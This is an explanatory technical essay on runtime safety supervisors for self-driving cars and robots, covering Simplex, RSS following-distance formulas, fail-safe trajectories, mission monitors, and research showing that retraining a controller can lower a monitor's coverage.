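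A supervisor can be less cautious if it has more information about the conditions. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the planner may accelerate only if the wall is at least 30.8 metres away. A supervisor with no information about whether the road is wet must always require this distance. With reliable information that the road is dry, it can require 21.0 metres instead, but only if the road stays dry until the car has stopped.

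*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, October 2026) applies this idea to a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. The fallback can recover from fewer states in some bends than in others, so before the robot drives, a program divides the path's possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, it computes a region of positions and headings from which the fallback provably returns the robot to the path. This takes over an hour and a half for each version of the fallback.

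During the drive, the supervisor estimates the curvatures that the robot might meet while recovering and keeps only the states that lie in the regions for all of them. Without this estimate, it would have to use the regions for every possible curvature, which would leave a smaller set of states. The calculation is quick because the difficult part is done before the drive. It took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds.

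Jäger and colleagues also gave the supervisor two fallbacks, a slow one that can recover from more states and a faster one. The supervisor accepts a command if either fallback could recover afterwards. In simulation, this let the main controller drift up to 0.71 metres from the path before the supervisor intervened, compared with 0.60 or 0.66 metres with a single fallback. The researchers reversed the robot's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never went more than one metre from the path.

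In those simulations, the robot moved exactly as the supervisor's model predicted. The real robot didn't. Jäger and colleagues repeated the test on circular paths and varied how far ahead the supervisor predicted the effect of a command. These are the totals for three choices of fallback and three curvatures:

| Prediction time | Interventions | Violations of the limit | Largest distance from the path |
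|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof requires a prediction time of only one control period, which is 0.05 seconds. With that setting, the robot broke the one-metre limit in more than half of the interventions and once ended up over 11 metres from its path. The induction was sound, but its assumption about the vehicle model didn't hold for the robot, because the model left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits.

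Predicting further ahead made the robot safer because the supervisor intervened earlier, but this also removed some of the freedom gained. All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred when the supervisor was combining two fallbacks and switched to the faster one during a recovery. The researchers chose the longer prediction times by experiment, so the good results at 0.75 seconds are test evidence and no longer follow from the proof. They suggest adding the missing effects to the model, which could restore a proven limit but would probably shrink the certified regions.

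They also had a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot along an urban test track, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the supervisor intervened briefly once per run, apart from some false alarms at the start and finish. The result is encouraging, but three runs on one track provide little evidence about how often the limit would fail in regular service.

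Engineers who use Simplex with learned controllers will therefore need tests as well as proofs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda also from October 2026, proposes Simplex as the layer that protects the system during operation. Formal verification would supply the safety rules for this layer, and testing would reveal how the system fails and help engineers set the thresholds for intervention. It also proposes that learned components report when they are uncertain or can't interpret a scene, so that the supervisor doesn't treat their guesses as measurements.

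## Supervisors for cars: safe distances and fail-safe trajectories

In traffic, unlike in the wall example, the car ahead can brake, the car alongside can change lanes and a pedestrian can step off the kerb. The proof by induction therefore has to assume limits on what other people might do, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent any of them from driving into it.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, use this example to argue that nobody can guarantee a car will never be in a collision. They set a narrower goal, that the car should never cause a collision and should make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas.

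They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this with road tests alone would take about 30 billion miles, and a company would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They don't think simulation solves this. A simulator might predict one planner's crash rate very accurately but fail on its successor, if the new planner makes an odd manoeuvre and nobody modelled how human drivers react to it.

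### The minimum following distance

RSS calculates how far a car must stay behind another one in its lane. In the worst case, the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind accelerates until its response time is over, and then brakes only as hard as the model requires. The distance between them must be at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where

- v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the lead car
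- ρ is the response time
- a is the greatest acceleration of the car behind during that time
- b is the least braking it then applies
- B is the greatest braking of the lead car.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The first three terms are the stopping distance from the wall example, with the response time in place of the control period. The last term, which the wall example lacks, is the distance the lead car covers while it brakes.

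The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, but it also rules out a collision on the way there because B is larger than b. Once the two cars have the same speed, the lead car slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the car behind accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The lead car stops after 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

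### The proper response

If the gap falls below the minimum, the car behind must make the proper response. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, or stay stopped if it has already stopped. The lead car must not brake harder than B. In the Simplex architecture's terms, the minimum distance marks the edge of the recoverable states and the proper response is the baseline controller. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs, to confirm that cars following the rule in one lane don't collide.

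RSS also defines a minimum distance sideways, assuming that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then stop drifting. Two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions, so the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts too close to the other, it has to stop drifting. A car following another in the same lane is already too close sideways, so it has to brake when the distance ahead becomes unsafe.

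A supervisor can work out the proper response to each nearby car separately and obey the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation short, but it works only because the required responses never conflict. If RSS required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car in front might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Such conflicts could also arise at junctions and merges because the roads have different shapes, so RSS adds right-of-way rules.

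Under RSS, when two cars collide, the one that failed to respond properly is responsible. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes this as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving, combined with permission to drive assertively. The line between the two depends on what a society accepts. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must still brake or swerve to avoid a collision, provided that it can do so without breaking its own duties to everybody else.

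### When the lead car brakes harder than assumed

In the example, the lead car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It would then stop after 20 metres instead of 25, and the car behind would need a gap of 45.4 metres. With a gap of only 40.4 metres, the car behind would, in the worst case, hit the stationary car at about 23 km/h.

The other assumptions leave some safety margin. If the car behind holds a steady speed during its response time instead of accelerating, it stops 38 centimetres short of the car in front. A broken assumption therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't always cause a crash.

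Under RSS, the driver in front is responsible for this collision, even if a child ran into the road and braking that hard was the right thing to do. The car behind followed its rule, so RSS does not count the collision against it, although its passengers may be hurt.

### Predicting every lawful movement

Pek developed a more general method at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), with support from BMW. His supervisor uses set-based prediction, which computes everywhere that other road users could be over the next few seconds, instead of applying a formula to each pair of cars. Althoff and Dolan had already tested an earlier version in drives with an automated car in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). They counted a planned movement as safe if the space their car might occupy never overlapped with the space others might occupy.

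In Pek (2020), *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, the program begins its prediction with every place a road user might be now, given measurement errors. It then adds every place the road user could physically reach and removes those reachable only by breaking the law.

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its position is known to within half a metre. It can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², and the speed limit is 14 m/s. After one second, its front bumper could be anywhere between 5.5 and 12 metres ahead of the measured position. After two seconds, the range is 5.8 to 25.8 metres. The range has grown from 6.5 metres long to 20, and this growth is why a supervisor can rarely approve a whole trajectory lasting several seconds.

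### Fail-safe trajectories

A supervisor doesn't need to approve the whole trajectory. It needs to approve the next short part, and to know that the car has a safe way out afterwards. Pek calls that way out a fail-safe trajectory. In every planning cycle, the supervisor does the following:

1. It receives the planner's intended trajectory and predicts the lawful movements of everyone nearby.
2. It finds the last moment on that trajectory from which the car could still escape every predicted movement.
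3. It computes a fail-safe trajectory that starts there and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing in a permitted place or following another car at a safe distance.
4. If it finishes in time, it stores the safe part of the intended trajectory together with the fail-safe trajectory, and the car carries out the safe part.
5. If it fails or runs out of time, the car carries out the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

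The stored trajectory works like the backup plan in Black-Box Simplex. It remains valid as traffic moves because the prediction covered everything other road users could lawfully do. Once the supervisor can verify a new intended trajectory, the planner regains control.

As with Simplex, developers could change the planner at any time, and Pek argues that only the safety layer would need certifying. Later systems use the same idea with different planners. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model chooses the manoeuvres, while set-based prediction and fail-safe trajectories keep the car safe. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each component that proposes a manoeuvre to supply a fail-safe trajectory with it.

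### Tests on a track and in recorded traffic

Pek tested the supervisor in a BMW 7-series on a fenced site in August 2018. He ran 127 experiments over two days, in weather from heavy rain to sunshine and at speeds of up to 15 m/s. The obstacles on the road were foam cars and pedestrians. Moving cars and pedestrians existed only in the computer's model of the surroundings.

For some of these tests he wrote a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one run it accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it. After seven seconds the supervisor intervened and stopped the car just in front of the obstacle. In another run the car was going faster, and the supervisor steered it into the next lane because it could still swerve but could no longer brake in time.

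He also ran the supervisor on traffic recorded around Munich, with three different planners. One of them ignored all other road users, which is worse than anything a retrained planner is likely to do. When the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic, the supervisor made it wait with all three planners. The planner that ignored traffic caused much rougher braking, at up to 6 m/s², but delayed the car by less than two seconds.

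The supervisor's protection depends on which movements count as lawful, as the third test on these recordings shows. A pedestrian looking at his phone walked along the pavement and then stepped into the road. Under Pek's rules, pedestrians don't cross in front of passing cars, so the prediction would normally have excluded this movement. Pek removed the rule for this pedestrian in advance, and the supervisor slowed the car in time. He suggests that a separate program could decide when to drop such rules. A distracted pedestrian's safety would then depend on that program recognising the distraction.

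The supervisor made the largest difference in a simulation with a learned planner. A reinforcement-learning agent drove on a three-lane ring road with about 50 other vehicles, choosing every 3.5 seconds whether to change lanes. It had no collisions in ten runs of about eight minutes when the supervisor limited its choices, but without the supervisor it crashed in nine of the ten, 30 to 412 seconds into the run.

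The result without the supervisor probably exaggerates how badly a learned planner would drive. The agent seems to have trained with the supervisor on, since Pek notes that it didn't also need to learn collision avoidance. The networks that Phan and colleagues trained on corrected commands had the same weakness when they drove alone. A company that retrains its planner behind a supervisor may end up with a planner that can't drive safely without one.

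### Computing time and intervention rates

A supervisor has to finish its calculations before the next planning cycle. In a later paper, Pek writes that existing methods of online verification were still too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second or more, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds per cycle. One part of his own method, which calculates states in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, takes a few milliseconds on an ordinary computer. The total computing time also depends on the traffic, because the program has to predict every road user separately. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore compute a rough, cautious answer first and refine it if time remains. At a crowded junction, the car would then drive more cautiously but would still have an answer.

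How often the supervisor intervened depended on the situation and the planner. In the recorded lane change, it always had a fail-safe trajectory ready and never used one. In the pedestrian scenario, where planning cycles were 0.6 seconds apart, it intervened in cycles 2 to 4 with all three planners. Two of the planners then reacted to the pedestrian themselves, but the one that ignored traffic needed repeated interventions. Even so, the car averaged 6.4 m/s with that planner, slightly faster than the 6.1 m/s it averaged with the best-behaved one.

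For a passenger, the share of interventions that were unnecessary matters as much as the total. Pek calls this share the false discovery rate. In a hypothetical example, if a supervisor intervenes 20 times and the car is in real danger in five of those cases, the rate is 75%. A method that allows for every lawful movement by other drivers will always produce some false alarms, because drivers rarely do the worst thing the law permits. Pek concludes from recorded traffic that the supervisor doesn't make the car overly conservative. But the drivers in a recording can't react to the supervised car, so these tests can't show how drivers would respond if it braked unexpectedly.

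He also asked 31 people to use a driving simulator to try adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed automatically. Each person drove through five dangerous motorway situations with and without the supervisor, and they felt safer and more comfortable with it. Some of that benefit may have come from the supervised version having information about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary version lacked.

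### A supervisor for software that keeps changing

*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) describes a supervisor designed specifically for driving software that developers update often or that keeps learning while customers use it. The inspection company TÜV SÜD supported the work, which also came from TUM.

One route to approval uses a rule in ISO 26262 that lets engineers divide a safety requirement between components. The supervisor must meet the strictest rating, level D, but the planner doesn't have to. The supervisor has to be simple enough to approve by ordinary methods, and every trajectory has to pass through it before reaching the controller.

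Collisions are only one way for a trajectory to be dangerous. Stahl and colleagues went through every connection between the car and its surroundings and asked what could go wrong there. This gave six requirements:

- The car recognises all objects correctly.
- The car doesn't cause a collision.
- The trajectory begins where the car actually is.
- The tyres have enough grip to follow it.
- The car can physically steer, accelerate and brake as planned.
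- The trajectory obeys the traffic rules, or the race rules in their example.

RSS distances cover collisions with other vehicles. For grip, the supervisor combines braking or acceleration along the road, a, with the sideways acceleration in a bend. At speed v in a bend of radius r, the trajectory must satisfy

√(a² + (v²/r)²) ≤ μg

where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is 9.8 m/s². Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 80 metres at 20 m/s and plans to brake at 6 m/s². Its sideways acceleration is 5 m/s² and the total is 7.8. On a road with a friction of 0.7, the tyres can provide only 6.9, so the car would slide. (The figures are invented.) A supervisor that checked only for collisions could approve this emergency stop and send the car off the road.

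The planner must supply an emergency trajectory along with each driving trajectory. If the supervisor rejects either, the car follows the last emergency trajectory that passed.

Stahl and colleagues tested the supervisor on 32 simulated dangerous scenarios, and it classified all of them correctly. The test was fairly easy to pass, because they accepted any alarm between an earliest and a latest moment defined for each scenario, and they acknowledge that these intervals were generous. The supervisor also raised no alarms on logged data from a full-size race car. Those runs were cautious, so they are evidence that it avoids false alarms, but not that it detects danger.

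The supervisor also assumes that the perception data and the friction estimate are correct. In the tests, vehicles shared information by radio to make the assumption about perception data reasonable.

In one scenario, another car overtook and came closer than the RSS minimum for about a second. The supervisor still rated the situation as safe, because the race rules make the car behind responsible for any crash.

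### Commands that are safe on the road but wrong for the trip

A car can avoid every collision and still go somewhere it shouldn't, as Waymo's robotaxis did when they entered closed lanes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a check for this kind of failure. Its monitor is given the checkpoints the car must pass, the regions it must avoid, its destination and its fuel limit.

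Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. At each step the car must keep a minimum distance from others and from the edge of the road, and a minimum time to collision. It must still be able to complete the trip. If any condition fails, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

The researchers deliberately gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or crossing a restricted region. They ran each method 108 times. One comparison method was a Simplex supervisor they adapted from *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-Enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, which Chen, Sifakis and colleagues presented in 2022.

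| Method | Trips completed | Entered a restricted region | Interventions per trip | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 44% | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| Simplex supervisor | 44% | 31% | 1.4 | 12.2 ms |
| Mission monitor | 73% | 15% | 5.4 | 0.08 ms |

The Simplex supervisor detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about the mission. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well Chen, Sifakis and colleagues' design prevents collisions, its intended purpose. A monitor that checked the mission rules only at the current moment detected faults in 41% of the runs, but it usually intervened too late, so the car completed no more trips than it did unsupervised.

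Tsai and Hariri also tested a learned controller, with 36 runs per method. It completed 28% of its trips alone, 25% with the Simplex supervisor and 75% with the mission monitor. They had not trained any part of it for this task, and its commands needed translating into the right format, so 28% is a low baseline.

The fallback controller is the weak part of this design. In all 30 trips that failed under the mission monitor, the fallback had taken over but did not rescue the trip. In 24 of them, more than a fifth of all runs, the car also violated the platform safety limits. Tsai and Hariri don't prove that the fallback can keep the car safe, and the monitor predicts only one future for the surrounding traffic instead of every lawful one. The framework is useful for catching bad commands, but it doesn't give the kind of guarantee that Simplex or RSS offers.

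The monitor rejected 1% to 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how many steps ahead it looked. These false-alarm rates are hard to judge because the sample may be small. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each may come from as few as six trips.

### What counts as safe

These supervisors use the word "safe" for different things, and a company that quotes a proof should say which one it means.

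| Supervisor | What it tries to prevent | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | A collision that the car causes | They brake and accelerate within agreed limits |
| Fail-safe trajectories, from Pek | Any collision while others obey the law | They may make any lawful movement |
| Race-car supervisor, from Stahl and colleagues | A crash for which the car is legally responsible | They keep to the RSS limits |
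| Mission monitor, from Tsai and Hariri | Crossing fixed safety limits or failing to finish the trip | They behave as a single prediction says |

The difference between avoiding a collision and avoiding blame is clearest when another driver follows too closely. In an invented example, a supervised car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle. The driver behind, travelling at the same speed and only 15 metres away, reacts after one second, brakes equally hard and hits the car at a relative speed of about 29 km/h. The supervisor followed its rules and the driver behind is to blame, but the passengers would have preferred a supervisor that counted this crash as a failure.

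Engineers accept the weaker definition because a supervisor that had to avoid every collision, whatever other road users did, could never let the car join traffic. But crash statistics count collisions whether or not the car is to blame, so a company can't infer a low crash rate from a proof that its car will never be to blame.

### Overcautious driving and disputed parameters

A supervisor that always expects the worst may drive so timidly that it blocks the road. How timidly depends on the numbers that engineers choose. These are the RSS distances for the example at 20 m/s, changing one assumption at a time:

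| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 40.4 m |
| Lead car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Lead car stops instantly | 65.4 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Own car brakes at 3 m/s² or more | 58.8 m |
| Own car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |

The safe distance here depends more on the assumption about the car's own brakes than on the disputed limit for the car ahead. Raising the car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the distance, while assuming that the lead car can brake at 10 m/s² adds only 5 metres. As in the wall example, reliable information about the road's grip therefore allows a shorter distance.

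Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, with different ones for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads. This would settle who is responsible after a crash, and it would stop companies from choosing optimistic values so that their cars can drive faster. But the values could still be wrong, because even if a regulator assumes that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², a car with good brakes on a dry road can brake harder.

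Gentler braking in the fail-safe trajectory can make emergencies more frequent. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 2.5 seconds if it brakes at 8 m/s², and in 5 seconds at 4 m/s². During the extra time, the regions that other road users might occupy keep growing, so the supervisor rejects more of the planner's trajectories. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution.

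### When braking is dangerous

Many safety proofs for cars end with the car standing still, but a stationary car isn't always safe. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) mentions the fast lane of a motorway and the inside of a tunnel as places where stopping can be dangerous. A supervisor there needs other manoeuvres, such as pulling over to the side of the road.

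Pek's method can meet part of this objection, because a fail-safe trajectory can swerve or settle in behind another car instead of stopping. Engineers can also forbid stopping in particular places. In the left-turn test, the fail-safe trajectory had to either stop the car before the junction or take it all the way across.

Traffic law sometimes forbids the safest option. In one of Pek's simulations, a car cuts in so closely that the supervised car can't brake in time. It can swerve into the next lane, but if an obstacle blocks that lane, only the hard shoulder is left. A supervisor that strictly enforces the current rules would then have to allow the collision. Pek recommends changing the rules so that automated cars may use the hard shoulder in an emergency.

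However, each added manoeuvre makes the supervisor more complicated, and engineers can trust it partly because it is simple. A supervisor that only brakes needs to know what is in front of the car, while one that changes lanes also needs to know what is beside and behind the car and where the edge of the road is.

### Checking layers in cars on the road

Companies have published much more about the principle of a separate checking layer than about the layers in their cars. Mobileye has published the RSS rules in full, with the formulas and the reasons for them. Waymo's checking layer is AI-based, so a proof about fixed rules wouldn't automatically apply to it.

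Törngren and colleagues reviewed safety reports from General Motors and Waymo in 2018. Both companies described duplicates of critical systems, and independent collision-avoidance systems built differently from the main software. The reports gave little detail about what happens when the duplicates disagree. This question is central for a supervisor, because its purpose is to resolve disagreements between the planner and the checker.

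BMW helped to fund the work on fail-safe trajectories that Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. TUM's announcement (2020) reported Althoff's view that the software could simplify the development of automated cars because it works with all standard motion-control programs. TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes a similar project with Ford. These projects show that carmakers take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that a formally verified supervisor is running in customers' cars.

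To check a company's claim about such a layer, an outsider would need its response time, its braking limits and its rules for other road users, which are enough to repeat the 40-metre calculation for a real car. They would also need the number of interventions per mile and the share that were unnecessary.

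## When a better controller made the supervised car less safe

Where engineers can't prove that a supervisor will prevent every crash, they can measure its coverage, the share of the crashes the planner alone would cause that the supervisor prevents. Coverage seems to offer a way around most of the retesting after an update. Suppose that a planner alone would crash once every 10,000 km and that its supervisor prevents 99% of those crashes. The supervised car then crashes once every million kilometres. After retraining the planner, the company would only have to measure the new planner's crash rate and take 1% of it. (The figures are invented.)

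Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this shortcut illusory, because coverage depends on the planner as well as the supervisor. They found no earlier studies of how a planner's training affects coverage, so they ran an experiment in simulation. Further training made their controller safer on its own but made the supervised car less safe.

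### Five controllers and one braking monitor

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network did everything from reading the sensors to steering and braking, so they call it a controller. They saved its weights at five points during training, which gave them five controllers, C1 to C5. More training didn't always help, and C3, for example, crashed more often than C2.

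The supervisor, called a safety monitor in the paper, has no learned parts and stayed the same throughout. Unlike the controller, it uses lidar. It estimates how fast the car is approaching an object ahead from two successive measurements, and brakes hard if the remaining distance is too short. This rule resembles the one for the car approaching a wall, but nobody has proved that this monitor always brakes in time.

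Terrosi and colleagues planned 150 trips through a simulated town, each with its own starting point and 15 further locations to visit. They ran each trip in four kinds of traffic: a default of 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, twice the pedestrians, twice the vehicles, and twice as many of both. They used four random seeds for each combination of trip and traffic, which gave 2,400 scenarios, and all five controllers drove every scenario.

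Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same commands with the monitor switched on. The monitor could raise an alert at any time, but it could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the car avoided the crash in the replay, the researchers counted the crash as prevented.

Two seconds is long enough to stop for a stationary obstacle. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres in that time. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres, which leaves about a second for the monitor to react.

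An ordinary second run might not have reproduced the collision. One false alarm early in the trip would have slowed the car, and the pedestrian it hit in the first run might have crossed the road before it arrived.

### Fewer crashes alone, more with the monitor

The clearest comparison is between C2 and C5, the two safest controllers:

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
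|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| | C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | C2 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.130 |
| | C5 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| | C5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | C2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.192 |
| | C5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the extra training cut the controller's own crashes by 26%, from 0.69 to 0.51 per kilometre. But coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60, and the supervised car's crashes rose by 18%, from 0.1725 to 0.204 per kilometre. The training removed about 41% of the crashes the monitor could prevent, but the crashes it couldn't prevent became more frequent. Terrosi and colleagues attribute C2's better result to a good match between its mistakes and those the monitor could correct.

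Averaged over the four kinds of traffic, the supervised car crashed 0.154 times per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 times with C5. A company that assumed C2's coverage still applied would have predicted 0.1066 for C5, 39% below the actual rate. It would have expected crashes to fall by almost a third, but they rose by 13%.

Other stages of training made the supervised car safer. Its crash rate fell from C1 to C2 and from C4 to C5 in every kind of traffic. The rate also rose once between neighbouring checkpoints even though the controller had improved. With twice the pedestrians, C4 crashed slightly less often than C3 without the monitor but more often with it.

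### Adding up the kinds of danger

The effect follows from simple arithmetic. Let r₁ be the rate at which the controller alone crashes in one kind of danger, and c₁ the monitor's coverage for that kind. With r₂ and c₂ for another kind, and so on, the supervised car's crash rate is

r₁(1 − c₁) + r₂(1 − c₂) + …

and the monitor's overall coverage is

(r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Training changes the rates r, so it changes the overall coverage even if the coverage for each kind of danger stays the same.

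Suppose there are two kinds of danger. The easy kind might be a stationary car ahead, with coverage of 0.9, and the hard kind a car arriving from the side, with coverage of 0.2. The rates below are invented crashes per million kilometres:

| | Coverage | Controller alone, before → after training | With monitor, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dangers | 0.9 | 8 → 2 | 0.8 → 0.2 |
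| Hard dangers | 0.2 | 1 → 2 | 0.8 → 1.6 |
| Total | 0.82 → 0.55 | 9 → 4 | 1.6 → 1.8 |

After training, the controller crashes less than half as often on its own, but the supervised car crashes more often. Removing an easy danger prevents only 0.1 crashes, because the monitor already prevents most of the crashes that easy dangers would cause, while each new hard danger adds 0.8. The training therefore has to remove eight easy dangers to make up for one new hard one.

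Coverage can fall even when the supervised car becomes safer. If the training had left the hard dangers at 1, coverage would still have fallen from 0.82 to 0.67, but the supervised car's crash rate would have dropped from 1.6 to 1.0. As long as coverage for each kind of crash stays fixed, the supervised car can become less safe only if some kind becomes more frequent. In the ContinualDrive experiments, the retrained planners failed scenarios that their predecessors had passed, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

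Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, had already worked out a general theory for any program with a separate checker. They show that a checker's coverage can't be defined without specifying the program it checks, or at least a range of possible programs. Fixing a bug that the checker always caught can make the system worse if the fix introduces a bug that the checker misses. The only improvements sure to help are those that correct some failures without causing new ones.

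They also warn against averaging coverage across kinds of situation according to how often each arises. The average has to give more weight to situations in which the particular controller fails more often. If the car in the example meets easy and hard situations equally often, weighting by how often they arise gives an average coverage of 0.55, which would put the supervised car's crash rate before training at 4.05 instead of the true 1.6. For a controller that fails mostly in hard situations, the same mistake would make the car look safer than it is.

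### Which crashes a braking monitor misses

Terrosi and colleagues didn't sort the crashes by type, so their results don't show which dangers became more frequent. Other experiments show that a simple safety rule can work well against one kind of danger and badly against another.

*NeuroNCAP* (2024) simulated imminent collisions for two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD. Correcting the planned trajectories to avoid detected objects helped much more against stationary obstacles than against vehicles coming from the front or side. A simple rule-based driver scored almost perfectly against stationary obstacles but crashed every time in the frontal and side scenarios, though at lower speed.

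*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) added an emergency brake to a network that plans from camera images. The brake follows fixed rules but relies on a learned detector to find obstacles. Averaged over two rounds of 150 simulated scenes, the brake reduced the number of scenes with a collision that was the car's fault from 34 to 11.

This brake addressed the network's failure to brake for slower or stationary vehicles ahead, which accounted for most of the collisions that were the car's fault in preliminary tests. In the first round with the emergency brake, 12 collisions remained. In six of them, the obstacle was about two metres to the side of the planned path and either never entered the area the brake checks or entered it too late. In two others, another road user came from the side or from behind on the left. The brake also couldn't stop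 the car from leaving the road, because the brake doesn't control steering.

If retraining made this network stop for stationary vehicles, the brake's coverage would probably fall, because a larger share of the remaining collisions would be of the kinds the brake misses. Hiratsuka and colleagues didn't test this. They had trained an alternative network but ran the brake with only one of the two.

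### How strong the evidence is

Terrosi and colleagues present their experiment as proof that the effect can occur and don't claim it is common in real cars. They stopped training early so that there would be many crashes to count. Without the monitor, the safest controller crashed about once every 3.4 km in default traffic. Even with the monitor, no controller averaged more than about 8 km between crashes. In a mature car, the effect could be larger, smaller or absent.

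The published results have no confidence intervals. Since each run ends at the first crash, a controller can have at most 600 crashes in each kind of traffic. Even with 600 crashes, chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one between 0.1725 and 0.204 about one time in ten. The difference between the averages, 0.154 and 0.174, is more convincing, at a little over two standard errors. The fall in coverage is much too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. These rough calculations treat the runs as independent. In default traffic, the increase is so small that rounding in the published figures could explain it.

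All five controllers came from the same training run, and earlier results from the same project showed a much weaker effect. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) reported coverage of 0.75, 0.82, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.74 for the five stages of training, in a workshop presentation with the same title as the 2022 paper. The 2022 paper doesn't explain why coverage fell so much further in the later results, so I would treat the size of the drop with caution.

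The monitor could brake only just before a recorded crash, so it could never cause one. This simplified the experiment but left out the important risk of braking on a false alarm. With C5 and twice the vehicles, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.8% of the safe simulation steps, or about five times per minute of driving at ten steps per second. These alarms had no effect in the experiment, but on a real road each one could make the car brake hard in front of the vehicle behind it.

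Hiratsuka and colleagues did let their brake act throughout the drive. In the first round, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. The car was also at fault for a collision in three scenes that had previously received a perfect score. They had chosen the brake's thresholds using the same 150 scenes, so the results may be too favourable to the brake.

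A better controller can also make the car less safe by triggering false alarms. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely, such as passing close to a parked lorry. The monitor might classify the manoeuvre as an approaching crash and brake unnecessarily. This could happen even if the monitor's coverage stayed the same.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. It would need several checkpoints of one controller, an unchanged supervisor and a way to test the supervisor on the crashes that each checkpoint causes. Researchers usually test a supervisor with one fixed driving system instead. For example, *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of driving rules that can attach to any trained network that provides the necessary information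 about the scene. The rules reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, but the test used a single network whose weights never changed, so the figure could be higher or lower after retraining.

### What a proof adds

These results don't contradict the proof for the Simplex architecture. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, a proven supervisor prevents every crash the proof covers, whatever the planner commands. Its coverage for those dangers is 1, so they add nothing to the supervised car's crash rate, even after the planner is retrained.

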